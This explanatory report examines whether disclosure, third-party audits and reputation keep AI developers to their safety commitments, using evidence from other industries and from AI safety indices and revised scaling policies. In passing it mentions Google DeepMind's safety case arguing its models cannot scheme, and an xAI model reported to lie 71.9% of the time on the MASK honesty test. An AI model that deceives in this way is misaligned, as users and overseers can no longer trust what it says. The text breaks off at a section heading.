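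Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Economists would call the bad ones lemons, because buyers cannot see their defects. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. A third of the lemons still had a high accuracy score, because their flaw was poor training data.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw accuracy scores. These six groups had 50 people each. Another group of 30 faced nine lemons and saw both accuracy and data quality, which identified the good system with certainty. The middle column below follows from the design, and the last column shows the gain from seeing accuracy scores.

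| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score gives a right answer | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 34% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The researchers assumed that participants working alone would be correct about 55% of the time, so a high score was worth following with three or six lemons but not with nine. The scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With six lemons instead of three, the better choices almost made up for the extra lemons.

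Participants with full information earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions than those who saw only names. Yet they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, even though most would have done better by always delegating. This lost them about 147 coins each. Participants without any scores learned little about the number of lemons over 30 rounds, even though they saw after each decision whether it had been right.

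The experiment tested only how users respond to disclosure, because the simulated systems could not choose what to reveal. Accuracy is also easier to recognise than a kept safety commitment. Still, the results give some reason for optimism about simple labels, because ordinary users acted on an incomplete score when they were shown one. The results also show why a developer might want such a label to stay incomplete. A lemon with a high score attracted users who would have avoided it if they had seen its training data.

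### Acts that are costly to fake

A developer that wants to prove its commitment can do something that an opportunistic one would find too burdensome. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, introduced this idea from evolutionary game theory to the study of AI developers. A beneficence signal is anything observable that conveys whether a developer's technology and methods are likely to benefit society, including the company's official statements, its actions, and what it leaves unsaid.

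A published set of ethical principles is a poor signal because a sincere company and an insincere one can issue the same text. Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot easily copy the leap. The bright colours of poisonous frogs are a less reliable signal because harmless frogs can copy them.

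Letting auditors read internal messages might be such a signal. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to a developer, and that a committed developer would lose 3 by granting this access and an opportunistic one would lose 8, because of what the auditors would find. Only the committed developer grants it. If both would lose 3, both would grant it and outsiders would learn nothing. If the committed developer would lose 6, neither would grant it. The size of the loss matters only because it differs between the two types, so a large donation to safety research, which costs every company the same, is a weaker signal than its size would suggest.

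Rosenstock also describes an earlier model, built with O'Connor, in which players who fail to cooperate can apologise. Apologies help cooperation survive if they lower the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake, the players meet often enough, and some players are willing to risk accepting an apology. Incident reports are similar in that, if reporting had no downside, an opportunistic developer would do it as readily as a committed one. An audience that wants to tell the two apart therefore has a reason to leave some downside to honest reporting.

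Signals also lose their meaning once people reward them. If customers start to prefer developers that have outside evaluators, an opportunistic developer has a reason to sign the narrowest agreement that still attracts those customers. Rosenstock's paper is conceptual and doesn't test this on real companies, but researchers could check the prediction by tracking how the terms of such agreements change over time.

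### Selective disclosure and checkable documents

A developer can mislead people without publishing anything false, because readers tend to assume that a document gives a fair selection of the evidence. Rosenstock gives the example of a company that emphasises its product's good performance on one measure and omits its poor performance on related ones.

Suppose that a committed developer passes each safety test 90% of the time and an opportunistic one passes 50% of the time. If both must publish the result of one test named in advance, a pass raises a developer's reputation, meaning the probability that it is committed, from 20% to 31%. If developers can instead run five tests and publish only a pass, 97% of opportunistic developers will pass at least one. A published pass then leaves the reputation at about 20%, even though the disclosure is true.

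Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, but argue that linked documents make this harder. They want a model's card, acceptable-use policy and licence to agree with one another, so that a misleading account in one would have to fit the others. They also propose outside audits and checks by the sites that host the models. For the largest developers, the equivalent would be a safety framework that names the required tests, a system card that gives the result of each, and an audit that compares the two. Readers could then see if a result was missing.

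A developer has less reason to hide an incident when a cover-up requires consistent statements in several documents. If each document independently has a 20% chance of giving the cover-up away, the chance of exposure rises from 20% with one document to 49% with three. Suppose reporting the incident means a loss of 4 and exposure means a loss of 10. The expected loss from hiding it then rises from 2 to 4.9, which makes reporting the better choice.

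Nobody has shown that linked documents reduce selective disclosure in practice, and few developers have them. Only 106 of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined mentioned an acceptable-use policy, and some developers combined usage restrictions with licences that did not permit them. There is better evidence that outsiders can use a detailed document. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a risk is acceptably low. In it, the company concluded that its models could not scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found substantial new concerns that affected how far the argument applied.

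Google DeepMind exposed itself to this criticism by being precise. Unless the audience counts vagueness against a developer, companies that write checkable documents will receive the most criticism, and their rivals will have a reason to stay vague.

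## What did mandatory disclosure and audits change in other industries?

Companies have less room to be vague when a regulator decides what they must publish, or publishes the facts itself. Governments have applied such rules to factories, mines, water suppliers, restaurants and hospitals, and economists have measured what changed afterwards. Safety can improve or worsen for many other reasons, so the most convincing studies compare companies that faced the new publicity with similar ones that did not.

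### Publicity about safety violations

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began routinely issuing press releases about employers it had fined at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Its regional offices sent them to local newspapers and the trade press. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 probably differed little from one fined $39,000, but it was more likely to appear in the news.

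Johnson mainly studied nearby workplaces in the same sector, comparing those near an employer just above the cutoff with those near an employer just below it. Over the next three years, a press release reduced the violations found per inspection within 5 km by 1.68, from an average of 2.3, according to Johnson's online appendix. That is a fall of 73%. Within 50 km, the reduction was 0.66, or 30%. Nearby employers also had fewer injuries.

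These estimates are imprecise because OSHA did not strictly follow its rule. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, so Johnson had to scale up a much smaller difference of 0.40 violations to estimate the effect of a press release. The 95% confidence interval for the effect within 5 km runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the average workplace had to begin with.

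Johnson also calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. He explained the figure to the magazine Safety+Health, which published it in *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of similar workplaces within 50 km over three years, and violations at these fall by 30% after a press release. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. (These rounded figures give 194 rather than 210.) The result depends heavily on the area counted. Johnson's 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and arrived at 40 or more. The comparison also leaves out any effect of an ordinary inspection on neighbouring workplaces.

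Publicity can matter even when the information is already public. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to include safety violations in their financial reports. These records were already on a government website, but few people visited it.

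*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines with registered owners to other mines, before and after the disclosure law. In the 2016 working-paper version, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

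The main weakness is that the disclosure law followed a disaster, and public anger might have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones even without the new reports. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that followed two fatal accidents and applied to all mines. Listed and private companies reacted to that law in the same way, which makes public anger a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

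Water suppliers have had to report violations to their customers since the late 1990s. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with national data. They matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones that did not, such as very small suppliers that only had to provide it on request. Disclosure reduced violations of health standards by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. But mailing the report rather than printing it in a local newspaper made little clear difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that the Massachusetts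 suppliers improved because the report reached every home.

Both water studies rely on official records, which miss some violations. A government audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-based violations to the federal regulator. If under-reporting varied with supplier size, the estimates could be wrong. Earlier research also found that suppliers sometimes timed or chose their water samples to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues could not test for this because they would have needed the paper files of more than 46,000 suppliers. Part of the 33% may therefore be violations that nobody found.

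### Was reputation the cause?

These studies measure conduct, such as violations and injuries, but not companies' reputations. They therefore cannot show that reputation caused the improvement, as it would in the waiver game or the trust game. Companies may also have improved because they feared the regulator or learned something about their own operations.

Johnson's study comes closest to separating these explanations. Employers might worry about a press release on a neighbouring firm because they fear similar publicity, or because it reminds them that OSHA issues large fines. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, favoured the second explanation, telling Safety+Health that the main effect was to raise the agency's visibility.

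Johnson reasoned that employers who were learning about OSHA's priorities would mostly fix the kinds of violation described in the press release. Those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the publicised kinds were rarer to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by 15%. The test therefore does not establish whether employers were learning about OSHA's priorities.

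Johnson's comparison of strong and weak unions is more convincing. A press release reduced violations within 10 km by 1.77 per inspection where unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. States whose laws weaken unions also showed no effect. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly demands from their workers. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, but an employer that feared only OSHA's fines should have reacted whether unions were strong or weak.

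In mining, investors seem to have been the audience that mattered. Mine owners had four business days to announce that an inspector had found an imminent danger. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around these announcements, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Still, investors may sell because they expect fines or a mine closure to reduce profits, without judging management's character.

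Water suppliers improved under little public pressure. Nearly all of them are local monopolies, and households that switch to bottled water still need the tap for everything else. The size of the improvement did not depend on customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned from measuring and reporting their own performance. The reputation models do not include this kind of learning. An AI developer that had to write up every incident might likewise discover problems it wanted to fix, regardless of what outsiders thought of the company.

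Restaurants provide more direct evidence about reputation. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gives a restaurant a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tend to free-ride on the chain's reputation. The incentive also varies with how many customers return, as the models predict. But reputation alone was not enough. Before Los Angeles required restaurants to display their hygiene grades, only 25% had hygiene worth an A, according to an article in *Choices* magazine.

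### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in January 1998. Inspectors already scored restaurants, but now each restaurant received a card with its grade, and most cities soon required it to display the card in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene scores rose by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

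Scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They found that admissions fell by 20% compared with the rest of California, and this became their best-known result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that researchers could identify.

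*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the result, then extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before grading began, and that illness then fell across the whole region. When the paper applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, it found almost the same apparent effect.

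Ho and colleagues also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Once the model allowed for different trends, the effect of grading disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness did decline in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but acknowledged that the decline was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The Southern California comparison is more relevant because those counties had the same outbreak, though it is imperfect because the Los Angeles cards may have influenced restaurants in neighboring counties.

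Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. Customers evidently used the grades, but whether kitchens became safer is less certain. Grades can also become less informative over time. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Daniel Ho's research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

The re-examination does not rule out an effect of grading on health. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so the number of admissions varies a lot from year to year. In the working-paper version, Ho and colleagues note that better research designs could miss even a substantial effect.

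### How effort moves towards what is measured

Publishing a measure can also do harm if people improve the number in a way that defeats its purpose. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compares elderly patients in these two states with patients elsewhere. Surgeons and hospitals began choosing healthier patients for surgery. Patients also found hospitals that suited them better, but overall, treatment used more resources and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The paper concludes that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run. Its main weakness is that it covers only the first few years, before doctors and officials had much time to adapt.

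The published figures accounted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the formula misses. Suppose the formula gives each of 100 patients a 4% risk of dying in surgery. The surgeon can tell that 20 are frail and have a 12% risk, while the other 80 have a 2% risk. A surgeon who operates on everyone will have a 4% death rate, as predicted. One who turns away the frail patients will have a 2% death rate and look twice as good without being any more skilled. If the frail patients have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, turning them away leads to 1.6 extra deaths on average.

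Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that rewarding one task more strongly can draw effort away from others that compete for the same time. When that happens, a weak incentive may be better than a strong one.

For example, suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours to divide between two equally serious risks, and the protection against each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives √50 + √50, or 14.1 units of protection. If a published score makes work on the first risk three times as valuable to the company, the team will spend 90 hours on it and 10 on the other. Total protection falls to √90 + √10, or 12.6 units. But if the company also pays for more hours because of the score, the loss may be temporary. With 125 hours split in the same 9-to-1 ratio, total protection returns to 14.1 units, and any hours beyond that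 are a net gain.

Not every disclosure rule has this effect. Christensen and colleagues found no increase in the violations that mines did not have to include in their financial reports. Baker and colleagues tested for a similar trade-off in drinking water, where disinfectant kills microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. Because customers worry more about microbes, suppliers could have used more disinfectant to avoid microbe violations, but by-product violations did not rise.

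In both industries, regulators also set limits on the things companies might have neglected. AI developers can shift their effort more freely. A developer that publishes test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons could improve those results by moving staff away from risks that nobody has yet designed a test for.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain plants there must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the client by reporting bad results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

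About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A clean report was therefore very weak evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, if the 7 reported violations were all real, only 41 of the 93 plants with clean reports were within the limit. That is a compliance rate of 44%, compared with 41% for all plants.

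The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Better detection also led to better conduct by the plants, as it had in the trust game. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It also provides little evidence about the effects of publicity, because the auditors reported to a regulator that could penalise or close a plant. The audits could therefore influence plants even if they did not care what their customers thought.

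### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation relies on confidentiality to learn about errors that nobody else would notice. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

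The regulator first tried to run the system itself in 1975, but many pilots did not trust a body that could take away their licences. NASA had no such power, which made its promise of confidentiality easier to believe.

Denmark provides evidence that legal protection increases reporting. A law passed in 2001 gave aviation staff confidentiality and immunity from punishment if they reported their mistakes. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) describes a rise in controllers' reports from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. The increase is too large to be chance, but the law also made it an offence not to report, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase confidentiality caused.

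More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Flying has become safer for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and no comparison isolates the effect of reporting. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

Removing names from reports yields information about hazards, but it gives up the incentive to behave well because a report without names cannot change an airline's reputation. Aviation partly solves this problem by having accident investigators publish their findings and name the airline, so a company cannot use confidential reporting to hide a crash. AI developers could similarly share near misses confidentially while outsiders investigated serious harm in public.

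### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

The successes share four features, at least in part. Inspectors or auditors could measure the outcome, someone could penalize the company for a bad outcome, the relevant events happened often, and someone outside the company checked the facts. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each feature holds for frontier AI (the most capable AI systems).

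| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Inspectors counted violations of written safety rules | Partly: auditors can check whether a promised test took place, but not how much danger remains |
| Audience able to act | Press releases worked where unions were strong | Partly: regulators, large customers and scarce staff have power, but the wider public has little |
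| Frequent events | Johnson's main estimate uses 9,761 inspections, while a few outbreaks dominated the restaurant data | Yes for minor incidents, no for catastrophes |
| Independent checking | Auditors in Gujarat became honest when plants no longer chose them | Mostly missing: developers choose their own auditors and can limit what they see |

Promises about routine conduct, such as running a test before each release or reporting incidents on time, come closest to meeting these conditions. An auditor can check them many times a year, and a customer can understand the result. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is much further from meeting them, because it rarely applies and the developer usually decides for itself whether a model is dangerous enough to hold back.

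It would also take a long time to find out whether disclosure was working. Suppose a new rule reduced a developer's incidents by 30%, about as much as the water reports reduced violations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 150 incidents before the rule and 105 after it, if incidents were independent. For a developer that had ten incidents a year before the rule, that would mean 15 years of data on each side, and its technology would change greatly in that time. Combining data from several developers would help, but there are only a handful, and a national rule would apply to all of them at once. The mine study had 151 registered owners and a large group of other mines for comparison.

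The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI is that developers' promises can cost much more to keep. One of the OSHA press releases described a poultry plant in Georgia that lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords where it needed fixed wiring. A plant can fix these problems cheaply, and the extra safety in the mines cost less than 1% of revenue. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly adds about 20% to its computing costs, and holding back a finished model could mean losing months of sales to a rival. Publicity that persuades an employer to install a guardrail may be far too weak to persuade a developer to hold back its best model.

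## Have published scores and frameworks kept AI developers to their commitments?

Outside groups have scored AI developers on their disclosures and safety practices since 2023. Companies have sometimes published more when a scorer asked them to. But while outsiders were grading them, four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause dangerous work.

### What a score of zero means

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included having outside experts test their models and protecting their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

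In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Two researchers independently assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

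The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, because its tables award full marks to Palantir, which scores zero in the text. The text also names Anthropic as the only company with a programme for detecting insider threats, so the tables are probably wrong.)

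A zero means the researchers found no published evidence that the company had kept that part of its promise. The company may have kept it without saying so, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Companies can most easily justify silence about security, where details could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can publish something about it.

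The 53% average is not the share of promises that companies kept, because it combines promises that can be kept privately with promises that require publication. Suppose that 100 companies promise to have a programme for detecting insider threats, and 40 have one, but only 12 describe it in public. The other 88 all score zero, although 28 of them (32%) kept the promise. If the promise is instead to publish a model's limitations, a company that publishes nothing has broken it, so every zero is a broken promise unless the researchers missed a document.

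Points can also overstate what a company did. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

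The researchers did not always accept the accounts some companies had published of how they met the commitments. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws, but had not said whether they covered its AI systems. Meta counted the documents it had published about its models as information sharing, while the researchers wanted sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Both sides could defend their reading because the commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them.

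The scores also cannot show whether signing the commitments changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. One of their searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could in principle get a point for something it did before signing. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the signers with similar companies that never signed.

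### Do companies disclose more when someone asks?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. Only some of its indicators concern safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

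The researchers used only public information for the first edition. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, a company disclosed something new on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company that appeared in both editions published something new. This is the best evidence from any of the scores that outside pressure changed what companies did, because the new information appeared in reports written for the index. But much of the new information concerned subjects such as computing power and the workers who prepare training data, and publishing it was far easier for a company than delaying a model would be.

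The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Several companies from the 2024 edition also lost points, so the new entrants cannot explain the whole fall. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some of those losses may come from the new indicators, but a few companies plainly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't disclose this in 2025.

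The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle, far below IBM's score of 95 and well above the 14 that xAI and Midjourney each received. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking may bring low-scoring companies up to the average without giving any company a reason to make costly improvements beyond it.

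### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to assessing whether developers keep their commitments, because its reviewers look at safety frameworks and how they change. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

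| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined such frameworks across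 the industry.

Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index's method penalises open models, whose users can adapt them and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a point, because an index built mostly on developers' own documents will miss safeguards that customers add. But Mistral has no safety framework, and a company that releases open models can still publish a policy on which models it would hold back.

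Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' statements are true, and that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. This edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI did not answer the survey. Its fall from fourth place to seventh may partly reflect that missing response.

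Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number that answer it. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Answering a survey also takes little effort, and all four companies that weakened their pause pledges answered this one.

### When is a promise broken?

Developers sometimes leave a promise in place and dispute what it requires. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three such cases. She writes as a critic, for a campaign group called the Midas Project that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, but she includes the companies' replies.

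In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators did not find the wording ambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

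In its framework, Google promises to evaluate a model again when an update makes it materially better. That same month, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which it had already evaluated, and later said it had also done further safety checks. A week after releasing this version of Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but the timing alone does not prove it.

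The xAI case is clearer because the company had published a numerical limit. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. xAI may have worked on that model until it passed, or the score may be a coincidence, and an outsider cannot tell which.

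These cases fit the earlier argument that vague promises are safer to make. xAI had only one excuse, and readers could judge it themselves. OpenAI could argue about what its own text meant, so even a careful reader may not be sure it broke a promise.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company changed its promise openly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

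The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with its successor, version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs stronger safeguards that are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of comparable models until security is adequate | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
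| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No promise to delay |
| Regular disclosure | Summaries of test results and safeguards with each deployed model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and public goals for future safety work |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | The same check, plus expert review of some risk reports |

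Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would pause unless it decided that a careless rival's conduct justified lower safeguards. That exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic overstates the old promise in version 3.0 by describing it as applying whatever other developers did. Anthropic now promises to delay only in the two situations in the table, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Neither situation applies if several developers are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, which is when a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice.

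The new version also added promises, which Anthropic (2026) described as measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Outsiders may therefore learn more about what Anthropic does but have fewer promises to compare it with.

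Anthropic said its main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

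Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Version 2.2 of the policy helps to explain the pressure. It required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed unless the company could show that a model was far enough below it. An uncertain test result could therefore trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, and the company interpreted its own results.

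The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions, the last on 8 July 2026. Three came before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, but the institute's reviewers still advised Anthropic to reverse the weakening of its commitment to pause.

### Was the race worth more than the reputation?

These developers may have weakened their pledges because they valued a good reputation less than their position in the race. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two equally advanced developers compete for a prize of 100, so each has a 50% chance of winning. A developer that pauses alone lowers its chance to 30%, which reduces its expected winnings by 20. If keeping its promise to pause preserves trust worth only 8, it will not pause.

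If both developers have promised to pause, either can raise its chance to 70% by secretly continuing, and gain 20. So a mutual promise also fails unless each can see what the other is doing. If the other would notice within weeks and resume work, cheating might raise a developer's chance only to 53%. It would gain 3 but lose trust worth 8, so it would keep its promise. In this example, a promise to pause alone holds only if trust is worth more than 20, while a joint promise can hold at a much lower value if rivals can check on each other.

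Anthropic's new text fits this pattern. The company promises to delay when it has a clear lead, because a pause would then do little damage, or when rivals have strong safeguards too. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. The Future of Life Institute found similar conditions in public statements from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

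The race cannot have made reputation worthless, however. Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use. It may have valued those restrictions for their own sake, or expected staff and customers to notice if it gave in. Either way, it kept one expensive promise in the same week it withdrew another. The company may have thought that losing government business would be less damaging than falling behind in developing new models, which could have threatened all its other goals.

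A developer that simply wanted fewer restrictions would probably also cite competition, because that makes the change sound responsible. The companies' statements are therefore only weak evidence that competition was the real reason.

### Was it an honest change of mind?

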